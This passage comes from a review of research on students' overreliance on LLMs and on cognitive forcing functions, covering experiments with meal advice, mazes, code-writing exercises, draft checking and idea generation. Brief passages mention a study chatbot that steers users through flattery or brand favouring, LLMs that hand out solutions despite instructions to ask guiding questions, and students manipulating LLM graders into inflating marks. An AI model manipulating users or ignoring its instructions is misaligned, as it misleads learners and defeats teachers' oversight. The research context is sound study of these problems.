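Here *m* is the number of students per group and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Dividing 80 students by 1.6 gives 50, so 80 students in 20 groups provide as much information as 50 who worked independently. This effective sample size would be 80 if ρ were 0 and 20, the number of groups, if ρ were 1.

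Analysing the data as 80 independent students gives margins of error that are too narrow. The correct margins are about 26% wider (the square root of 1.6 is 1.26), so chance could easily explain some results that appear significant. For anything the group produces together, such as the final list, the sample size is 20 groups.

Recruiting more groups helps more than making groups larger. The same 80 students in groups of five would provide only as much information as about 44 independent students. If the Monday class gets the LLM and the Tuesday class doesn't, the study has only two clusters, however many students attend. Any difference between the classes might come from the LLM, the teacher or the day of the week.

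### Common misreadings

- Treating low LLM use as independence. A debater who never touches the laptop may be repeating whatever the team's AI user reads out. The record has to cover the whole group.
- Treating every wrong answer as overreliance. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 quiz conversations with ChatGPT, and in 66 of them students followed correct advice and still got the answer wrong. What counts is whether a student accepted a wrong suggestion.
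- Treating an overreliance rate of zero as a sign of care. Tom will accept no planted errors if he makes no decisions, so blank answers need a separate count.
- Treating rereading as checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* found that people who overrelied kept going back to the LLM's responses throughout the task. Those who overrelied less read the task carefully at the start, verified the response and then worked more independently.
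- Taking students' word that they aren't dependent. People surveyed for *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) didn't report a strong sense of dependence on LLMs, but they may not see their reliance as a problem. Only an unaided test can show what they can do without one.

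## How cognitive forcing functions work and what experiments on decisions found

Cognitive forcing functions make people think about a decision before accepting an AI's answer. In the best-known experiment, they helped people catch wrong advice but didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also used correct advice less. Later tests have had mixed results. Participants in the main experiments decided alone, so the findings concern overreliance and don't show whether forcing functions stop people from leaving work to teammates.

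### From diagnosis to AI advice

A doctor who has seen flu all week may assume the next patient with a fever has it too. One cognitive forcing function would be a box on the patient's form where the doctor must write another possible diagnosis and a reason for ruling it out. The box prompts the doctor to reconsider the diagnosis without providing new information.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos apply the idea to AI advice and distinguish such steps from teaching doctors about bias. A doctor who has taken a course still has to remember the lesson when making a diagnosis, whereas the form requires an alternative every time. They cite medical research in which steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

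The medical evidence is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnostic decisions, and another in which training in forcing strategies didn't reduce students' errors. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) ran a randomised trial of SLOW, a mnemonic meant to make doctors slow down and think about the case. They tested it with medical professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America, using cases that tend to provoke biased answers. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, SLOW made no detectable difference to diagnostic accuracy.

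Doctors in these studies had to come up with the first answer themselves, whereas people who get AI advice start with an answer already on the screen. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely weigh the AI's explanations one by one, because doing so takes effort. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Designers had hoped that explanations would protect people by leading them to reject answers supported by bad reasons. A forcing function is supposed to get people to read the explanation critically.

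### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. Participants chose the ingredient and its substitute from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient about one time in ten, and both the right ingredient and the best substitute about one time in a hundred.

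The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It was right about the high-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was always low in them. Given chicken, rice and broccoli, for instance, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. A careful participant could notice the mistake, because the photograph appeared next to a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

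| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's list of ingredients and its top four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each |
| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure |
| Forcing: ask for the advice | The same advice and explanation, but only after pressing a button |
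| Forcing: decide first | No advice until they had made their choice, then the advice, the explanation and a chance to change their answer |
| Forcing: wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the advice and explanation after 30 seconds |

All three forcing designs included the same explanations as the plain explanation design and differed only in when and how people could see them. Later summaries sometimes contrast forcing with explanations, as if each participant had received one or the other.

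Each forcing design has its own rationale. People who ask for advice may read it more carefully, while unrequested advice can provoke resistance. People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may be curious about why it disagrees. During a 30-second wait, people may work out an answer and then check whether the AI's explanation supports it. None of the designs can guarantee this, since people can request the advice immediately, enter any answer to get past the first step, or ignore the task during the wait.

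The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the results of 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of every 12. Only about 44 people used each design with AI advice, so the researchers pooled the two explanation designs and the three forcing designs for the main analysis. Differences within each pool were not significant, so the experiment can't show which forcing function works best.

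### Fewer accepted errors, no gain in accuracy

These are the results for the first choice, finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient:

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

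When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with explanations answered correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Cognitive forcing functions raised the 8% to 27%, recovering 19 of the 41 percentage points lost. The gain came from people following the AI less, since they made other mistakes about as often as before.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice should have protected everyone who could answer the question unaided. If people who decided first did as well on their first attempt as people without AI, about half had chosen the right ingredient before they saw the wrong advice. Yet their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people in the other forcing designs, and accuracy across all three designs was only 27%. Many of the people who decided first had therefore probably given up a correct answer.

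Across all the questions, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with explanations (56%). Both were well above the 42% that people achieved alone, but well below the 75% they could have reached by accepting every AI recommendation.

Results were weaker for the full swap, in which participants also had to pick the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 3% to 9%, still half of the 18% that people achieved without AI. The fall in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant. Across all questions, people made the best swap 35% of the time with explanations and 33% with forcing.

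### When forcing pays

If forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong, it must have cost something when the AI was right, or overall accuracy would have risen. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the experiment as showing that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. *To Trust or to Think* doesn't give a separate accuracy figure for the questions that the AI got right, but its averages imply one. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

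overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

With explanations, 0.56 = 0.75 × *a* + 0.25 × 0.08, so *a* is 0.72. With forcing, 0.57 = 0.75 × *b* + 0.25 × 0.27, so *b* is 0.67. Forcing therefore gains 19 percentage points on each question the AI gets wrong and loses about five on each question it gets right.

Whether forcing improves accuracy overall depends on *p*, the share of questions the AI gets right. The gains and losses balance when 0.19 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05 × *p*, or *p* ≈ 0.79. By this calculation, forcing helps only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time.

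| AI is right | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 46% | 51% |
| 75% (the actual experiment) | 56% | 57% |
| 79% | 59% | 59% |
| 95% | 69% | 65% |

This calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages, which the researchers had adjusted because each person saw only two designs. Rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 75% to 84%, and chance adds more uncertainty than that. Forcing came out one point ahead overall, but the break-even point would be 95% if its true advantage were four points and 68% if it were really two points behind. For the full swap, the same method gives only about 56%. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI, though they might check less if they rarely saw a mistake.

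The direction of the result is more certain than the exact number. As models improve, there are fewer mistakes for a forcing function to catch and more correct answers it can interfere with. It also takes time even when the model is right. If the four students had to wait 30 seconds for the chatbot's answer on each of 20 leftover dishes, this would take ten minutes in total.

Forcing could still be worthwhile with a very accurate AI in two cases. The first is when the AI's rare mistakes are serious. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but selling unsafe food is worse than throwing away good food. If following the chatbot's wrong advice did five times as much harm as not following its right advice, the break-even point would rise from 79% to 95%.

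The other option is to use forcing only where the AI is likely to be wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues also propose. Suppose an AI is right on 97% of 80 easy questions and 62% of 20 hard ones, or 90% overall. By the figures above, forcing people on all 100 questions would leave them with between two and three fewer right answers, while forcing them on only the 20 hard questions would give them about one more. This requires software that can identify which questions are hard for the AI. Warning people about those questions may not be enough, because participants who saw the AI's confidence did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

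### When the aim is practice

A student who cares only about getting the highest score should accept every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time, because on the figures above, people who tried to think for themselves would score 65% or 69%.

But where practice is the goal, the break-even point can't show whether students should decide first. A student who decides first has to attempt every question, including those the AI would have got right. These attempts may be the most useful part for the student, but the calculation counts only the final answers. The fairest measure would be an unaided test some time later, which the meal experiment didn't include.

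*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered the AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them. This is some reason to prefer forcing functions that make a student produce something. An answer written before the advice arrives is at least evidence that the student tried, whereas a 30-second wait provides no evidence of what the student was thinking about.

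### The cost of checking

Another approach is to make mistakes easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance isn't an inevitable failing of human thought. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and tends to choose whichever seems to offer the most for the effort, often without being aware of choosing. In simplified form, a person checks when

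chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > extra effort of checking

Suppose Jonas thinks the chatbot is wrong about one dish in five. He would spend up to ten minutes to avoid a mistake, so checking a verdict is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes to him. Checking takes three minutes, so he accepts the verdict. If a clearer explanation cut the checking time to one minute, he would check.

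A compulsory two-minute wait could also lead Jonas to check the answer. He can do most of the checking during the wait, so it takes only one extra minute. This fits the suggestion by Vasconcelos and colleagues that forcing functions work by making it more burdensome to simply rely on the AI. But if Jonas thought the chatbot was wrong only one time in 20, he would give up at most half a minute to check, so he would spend the wait on his phone. A more accurate chatbot can therefore make the forcing function less likely to prompt checking, as well as leaving fewer errors to catch.

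Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 people in total, none of whom used a forcing function. Participants decided which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, a highlighted route had no detectable effect on overreliance. On the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following a marked route takes much less effort than solving the maze. A written route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it also took a lot of effort.

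The most obvious explanation, a route that changed colour after crossing a wall, had the largest effect, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, participants were willing to give up pay for an explanation, and gave up about 19 more credits, out of 100, for a highlighted route than for a written one.

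These results may explain why explanations alone had so little effect in the meal experiment. Comparing a list of ingredients with a photograph takes about as much effort as finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient yourself, and participants earned a bonus only if they had the best score in their batch.

The colour change, however, required software that already had the location of the mistake. A chatbot that could locate its own mistakes that reliably could correct them before answering. A more realistic version for the canteen would put the relevant storage rule next to each verdict, so that a student could compare the two in a few seconds. That should reduce overreliance, but students would get less practice than if they had to remember the rule themselves.

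### Where forcing fell short

Other experiments suggest that the benefit in the meal task doesn't carry over to every decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise a 2026 experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of the AI's bias on their decisions.

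One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only if people have something to check the advice against. In the meal task, the missing ingredient was in the photograph, and people without AI found it about half the time. Someone judging whether a patient may become violent has nothing similar to check. The same limit applies to students, who may know too little about a new subject to recognise bad advice however long they think.

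In an earlier experiment on emergencies, changing the form of the advice kept the AI's bias out of people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often if the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When a biased AI only flagged information about the case, their decisions remained unbiased. A chatbot for the canteen could similarly point out that a dish contains cooked rice and leave the students to decide whether to sell it.

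Another kind of forcing is to withhold part of the AI's solution, so that people have to work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, de Jong and colleagues found in 2025 that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. That fits the argument about the effort of checking, because a complete solution leaves people less to work out before they can see a mistake. The choice is harder for learners, because working out the missing part gives them practice.

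Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested forcing during a longer conversation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. An on-screen cartoon dog warned some participants when separate software detected manipulation. Others got the warning and also had to write a response, which was the forcing function.

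| | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning with a written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a significant difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a response may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. The two warnings also didn't differ significantly, and each group had only 30 people. So the experiment found no benefit from forcing, but it doesn't show that the written response made the warning worse.

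Two other groups learned about manipulation before the conversation, one with a forcing exercise and one without. Neither followed the chatbot significantly less than people who had no help. A briefing at the start of a session may come too long before the decision to help, a weakness that medical researchers also saw in teaching doctors about bias.

### Who benefits and who objects

People may avoid a system that makes them think harder, even if it helps them. In the meal experiment, participants rated each design from 1 to 5. They found the forcing designs more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but neither difference was significant. They found the task equally difficult with both.

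Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designs trade off acceptability against how well they protect people. They found that when the AI was wrong, people who rated a design higher for trust and preference tended to do worse. This correlation doesn't prove that protection makes a design unpopular, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes, whatever the design.

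The objections came mainly from people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. The researchers measured it with a short questionnaire and split participants at the median score. The higher-scoring half liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the explanation designs, while the other half rated the two about the same.

Yet the half that objected also seemed to benefit more, as these results for questions that the AI got wrong show:

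| | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Made the best full swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

On the first measure, both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts. On the other two, only people with a high need for cognition improved significantly, but that doesn't show that they improved significantly more than the others. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one half and 13 in the other, and with so few people in each, the difference could be due to chance.

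People with a low need for cognition already overrelied less, but this doesn't mean they were more careful. When given explanations, they gave wrong answers of their own on 38% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 16% for the half with a higher need for cognition.

Other evidence on need for cognition is patchy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as an important trait for software to adapt to, but cites only one experiment linking it to the benefits of forcing. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that de Jong and colleagues found similar effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to influence how much explanations helped on the hardest mazes, but found no such influence. On medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations made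 more difference to people with less need for cognition.

For group work, it matters whether forcing functions help students who prefer to avoid effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing functions for people with a low need for cognition, who didn't seem to mind the existing ones. The psychiatric experiment casts doubt on this because its three forcing functions failed particularly among those people. Offering explanations that take little effort to use may suit them better than adding effort, at least when the aim is to catch mistakes.

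## Choosing a forcing function for generated text, code and ideas

Forcing functions are harder to design when an LLM produces a whole draft, program or list of ideas. In the meal experiment, people judged a short recommendation that was either right or wrong. A draft can have one good paragraph and one misleading one, and a list of ideas usually has no single right answer.

Checking also takes longer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions for AI-written text. In one of their tasks, people received 971 words of product reviews and a 521-word AI analysis of them. Reading both takes about six minutes at 240 words a minute, and judging the quality of the analysis takes more time.

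A forcing function in a chatbot also has to keep working throughout the conversation, because students can keep asking for the answer. A student who gets a hint instead can reply "I give up", start a new chat, or ask the chatbot to answer the question that was meant to make them think.

### When to require thinking, and what kind

A teacher has to decide when students must think (before, during or after seeing the output) and what they must do. These are some possibilities for the canteen exercise:

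| | Before the output | While it appears | After the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempt | List five ideas | Work out an idea's details as the chatbot asks about them | Rewrite the weakest suggestion |
| Prediction | Guess what the chatbot will suggest | Say what the next step of its plan should be | Estimate how much food a suggestion would save |
| Reason | Explain why your best idea would work | Defend each choice before the next part appears | Say why you kept or rejected each suggestion |
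| Search for assumptions | List what you would need to know about the canteen | Look for missing information in each step | Name something a suggestion takes for granted |

Students get the most practice at producing their own work when they think before seeing the chatbot's answer, because they have nothing to copy yet. But a student who knows very little about the subject may have nothing to write. Thinking after seeing the answer gives even a beginner something concrete to examine, though by then students may have stopped looking for a better answer.

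### Making novice programmers work for the code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with learners, in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. They built seven techniques that students had to complete before using an AI-written program.

| Technique | What the student does |
|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Types over every line of the code while explanations appear beside it. After two wrong attempts at a character, the software moves on. |
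| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Drags scrambled lines into the right order and indents them. A hint button marks misplaced lines and shows which way to move them. |
| Verify-and-Review | Finds and fixes three or four errors that the AI has inserted. The hints become more direct until they give the correct code. |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turns a plain-language outline of the solution into working code, with hints that can end in the code itself. |
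| Explain-Before-Usage | Reads the code, then answers three to five questions about parts of it. The AI scores each answer and reveals the right one after three tries. |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Picks what the program should do next from several options. The right choice reveals the next line, and this repeats until the program is complete. |
| Trace-and-Predict | Steps through the code with a sample input and watches the variables change. At difficult points, the student must predict a value, with three tries before the answer appears. |

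The first experiment involved 82 students from a university course on data structures. Kazemitabaar and colleagues used a short test to form eight groups of 10 or 11 students with similar ability. Seven groups each used one technique, and the eighth received just the code with an explanation. After a warm-up, the students did four training tasks with AI, then wrote two similar programs from scratch without AI.

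The second experiment, with 42 students from the same kind of course, tested improved versions of two techniques. In Lead-and-Reveal, students now wrote a short answer instead of choosing between options, and in Trace-and-Predict, they also explained the code. Every student used both techniques and the plain version, each on a different topic. After a 15-minute break, they filled in missing lines in six programs without AI.

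| | Unaided score, first experiment | Unaided score, second experiment | Time with the AI, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation only | 31.5 | 57.6 | 7.8 minutes |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 55.0 | 14.3 minutes |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | 64.3 | 20.9 minutes |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | 54.1 | – | – |

None of the differences in unaided scores was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the results were compatible with Lead-and-Reveal adding about 55 points or nothing. Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 153 students for a reliable test, but this figure assumes the true differences are as large as the observed ones. Lead-and-Reveal ranked first in the first experiment but last in the second.

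The extra time matters because students could have spent it on more practice. In 45 minutes, a student could complete nearly six tasks with the plain version, three with Lead-and-Reveal or two with Trace-and-Predict. Neither experiment compared the techniques with spending the same time on extra tasks, or with practice without AI.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favour Lead-and-Reveal, partly because it seemed to help students judge their own ability. After each training topic, students rated their confidence that they could write similar code alone. These ratings correlated with later scores at 0.26 after Lead-and-Reveal, 0.16 after the plain version and 0.15 after Trace-and-Predict. Only the Lead-and-Reveal correlation was significant, but that doesn't show it was significantly higher than the other two. Its p-value of 0.017 also matches a sample of 84, which suggests that the analysis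 treated the two test results from each of the 42 students as independent. With a sample of 42, a correlation of 0.26 would not be significant.

A better argument for Lead-and-Reveal is that it made students work on the problem without making the task feel harder. They scored lower on its questions (58%) than on Trace-and-Predict's (76%), yet reported about the same cognitive load as with the plain version. Trace-and-Predict increased the load. Students said Lead-and-Reveal guided them through the problem and encouraged logical thinking, though some disliked having to follow the AI's solution when they had another in mind. In the first version, one student felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing".

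Some of the other techniques kept students busy with the wrong thing. One student called typing over the code "extremely annoying". Several found the inserted errors confusing, and one said the hints had turned into "straight-up corrections". The puzzle sometimes rejected line orders that would have worked just as well, which is a problem for any forcing function that expects one right answer.

Forced checking may also replace checking that students would have done anyway. In the first experiment, students who were given the code without an exercise ran it about four times afterwards, while those who had used Trace-and-Predict ran it less than once on average. Kazemitabaar and colleagues point out that the Trace-and-Predict group had already watched the code run.

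Other studies give more support for withholding answers. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school maths students. After losing access to AI, students who had used an ordinary version did worse than students who had never had it, but students whose AI had safeguards for learning did not do worse. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports 45% better learning outcomes with guided hints than with a baseline AI, and no significant increase in perceived workload.

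All the code in the two programming experiments was correct, apart from the errors that students knew they had to find. The results are therefore about dependence and do not show whether the techniques reduce overreliance.

### Questioning a finished draft

To test overreliance directly, Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan, usually six steps long, and a draft that followed it. They rated whether the output was ready to use, completed a forcing function, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI.

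Each participant had one of four versions throughout:

- With the Assumptions prompt, they picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed. They could choose from a list or write their own answer, and had to do this for at least one step.
- With the WhatIf prompt, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- With the combined prompt, they did both, starting with assumptions.
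- With no prompt, they clicked "Proceed".

Suppose the chatbot's plan for a report on canteen waste includes ranking the ideas by how many kilograms of food each would save. If Ines looks for assumptions, she might notice that nobody has weighed the waste. If she instead asks what would happen if the ranking were wrong, she may conclude only that the report would be worse.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. The drafts repeated these errors. The researchers counted a participant as overrelying on the AI if they accepted one of these outputs in their feedback without recognising the problem. They also counted how often participants wrongly rejected the two sound outputs.

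Overreliance was lowest with the Assumptions prompt and highest with WhatIf, but the effect was small (Cramér's V = 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). If people accepted about half of the faulty drafts overall, that would mean a gap of roughly 19 percentage points between the two prompts. Overreliance with the Assumptions prompt was not significantly lower than with no prompt, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing Assumptions over WhatIf than for adding a prompt.

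The test apparently also treated each person's three judgments as independent. A second analysis allowed for the repeated judgments, but its results point the other way, with accuracy at 33% for Assumptions, 52% for no prompt and 58% for WhatIf. This analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers, since it also shows people doing better on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. If so, accuracy was highest with the Assumptions prompt, but the difference from no prompt is still not significant in the corrected comparison.

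The prompts didn't significantly change the tasks' cognitive load. Combining them didn't significantly reduce overreliance either. Participants found the combined prompt more mentally demanding than Assumptions alone (effect size *r* = 0.12), but rated it significantly more helpful than either single prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that people found WhatIf more helpful than Assumptions, although the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred Assumptions and four preferred WhatIf. A teacher who asks students which prompt helped them most may not learn which one helped them catch mistakes.

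The interviews suggest how the Assumptions prompt might work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. Both prompts led people to go back to sources they had barely looked at.

The two prompts required different kinds of thinking, but they also differed in how their content was produced. For the Assumptions prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan, while the WhatIf questions came from a template. People with the Assumptions prompt therefore had specific statements to compare with the source, which may have made errors easier to find. A teacher who just tells students to "look for assumptions" may get a weaker effect.

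### Letting the LLM ask the questions

For ideas, a forcing function can make the user develop the idea while the LLM asks questions. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared this approach with letting the LLM do the writing. They analysed results from 486 people in the UK who each thought of a new use for a car's features, such as its cameras or speakers.

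Participants worked in one of five conditions. Some worked alone, and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. In the other three conditions, participants first wrote down their own idea. In the rewriting condition, the LLM turned that idea into a finished proposal, which they could edit. In the suggestion condition, the LLM offered three alternatives and then three ways to develop the one they chose. In the question condition, it supplied facts and comparisons from other fields to help them find alternatives, then asked questions about the one they picked.

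If Jonas typed "smaller plates", the rewriting version would return a polished paragraph. The question version might return a question about what the canteen should do when people come back for seconds, and he would have to work out the answer.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas. Software measured diversity by how far each idea's meaning was from the average meaning of the other ideas in the same condition.

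| | Quality | Diversity | Felt ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| LLM rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| LLM suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| LLM asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Only rewriting and questions significantly improved quality over working alone. Rewriting produced the highest ratings for the least effort, so a student who cares only about the mark has good reason to choose it. With questions, people reported about as much effort as when working alone, which a teacher would want from a practice exercise.

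Maier and colleagues also examined 20 conversations from each AI version to see how much people had added. In the rewriting version, 90% accepted the LLM's text without developing it. In the suggestion version, 25% added nothing and 55% added only minor details, even though people found the task almost as demanding as those who answered questions did. In the question version, everyone in the sample developed their idea substantially, and 40% also added something new. One person who had proposed using car cameras for video calls learned that such cameras can work in low light, and turned the idea into a personal security system.

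These differences result partly from the design. People in the rewriting version could write only ten words at first, so that the LLM would do most of the writing. The question version also provided facts and comparisons, which may have helped as much as the questions did.

In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, all under the same 15-word limit. As before, questions and rewriting improved quality and suggestions did not. But this time, ideas were more diverse with suggestions than with rewriting.

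Neither experiment included an unaided test. Maier and colleagues cite research by Kumar and colleagues in which people who had seen an LLM's ideas could do worse when they later had to think of their own. Answering questions might prevent this.

### Requiring an attempt first

The simplest forcing function for a classroom is to make students write something before they open the chatbot. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) describes a design in which students must commit to an answer and their reasons first. The assignment has to require this attempt. An instruction in the chatbot's prompt can't enforce it, because students have already asked for help by the time they read the chatbot's first reply.

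Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, tried this approach for a semester with 14 students in a statistics course. The students thought about a problem alone, discussed it with ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" and then reported how their thinking had changed. They handed in their chat logs, and part of their mark depended on how well they had used ChatGPT.

Students' confidence in statistics rose, but their scores on a critical thinking test did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so neither result shows what the thinking partner contributed, and a semester of statistics should make students more confident anyway.

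The logs are more useful because they record what students did after their own attempt. Most often, students pasted in their answers and asked ChatGPT something like "are all of my answers correct?" Many then copied its reply unchanged below their own answer. A few skipped the attempt and pasted in the reflection question itself. A smaller group asked questions beyond the assignment, such as whether a short version of a test could replace a longer one.

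Students who attempt an answer before using the chatbot therefore need a second task afterwards. They could be required to change one part of their answer, or to defend one part that the chatbot criticised. Zahra and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT often ended with a question such as "Does that make sense?", and students said yes and moved on. The researchers are considering instructing it to end with an open question instead.

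Questions may work better when they are specific to the subject at hand. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two prototypes that required users to write down their own thoughts before getting more help. Thirteen people used one to discuss paintings, with questions such as whether their interpretation would change if the artist had worked during a revolution. Twelve software practitioners used the other, which included questions about privacy risks. Some users found the questions engaging, and others mildly frustrating. Experts sometimes felt talked down to, while beginners could give the systems too much authority.

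von Davier and colleagues suspect that simply asking "Why?" would have worked less well, but they didn't test this. For the canteen, the equivalent would be to ask how the kitchen could know by ten o'clock how many portions to cook.

Requiring students to attempt a task first also delays the chatbot's answer, and the delay alone might help. To separate the two effects, *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares writers who unlock an AI by working on their essay with writers who get it after a similar delay, whatever they do in the meantime. A teacher could run a simple version by having half the groups write ideas for five minutes before using the chatbot while the other half just wait.

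### How students get round the extra work

Students facing a deadline have more reason to look for shortcuts than the paid volunteers who usually take part in experiments. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research on older tutoring software in which 72% of students' requests for help were unproductive attempts to game the system. When an LLM marks the answers, some students have manipulated it into giving high scores to work that didn't meet the criteria. LLMs can also undermine the exercise, since they often give away the solution even when instructed to ask guiding questions.

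Software can detect some shortcuts. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) suggests looking for large pastes and sudden jumps in quality, then asking the student to explain the reasoning. It also warns that purely technical detection is an arms race that educators can't win.

Making it slightly less convenient to use an LLM's output without reading it may help a little. *Flowcode* (2026), a programming tool for students, removed the button for copying code and revealed explanations one step at a time. Eight of nine users clicked through the steps, though this doesn't prove that they read the explanations. One user said that without the copy button they read the code line by line.

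A forcing function can also be worth using even if it makes little difference to the product. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), programs by novices who had to pass an "Explanation Gate" scored 89.1% for how well they worked, compared with 92.4% for programs by novices with unrestricted AI. A test without AI is a better place to look for the benefit.

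The best choice depends on what the exercise should train. To practise coming up with ideas, students should make their own attempt first and then answer questions about it. Searching a draft for assumptions is better suited to learning to judge it. When working on a program, students can say what the next step should be if they are learning to solve problems, or predict what the code will do if they are learning to read it. These suggestions are based more on what each technique makes students practise than on proven gains. Students in the studies used some of the workarounds in the table below, and the others are easy to foresee.

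| Technique | Required act | Evidence | Cost | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt first | Write an answer and reasons before opening the chatbot | Small pilot with no comparison group; critical thinking scores unchanged (Zahra and colleagues) | Time; hard for beginners | Type filler, or get the attempt from a second chatbot |
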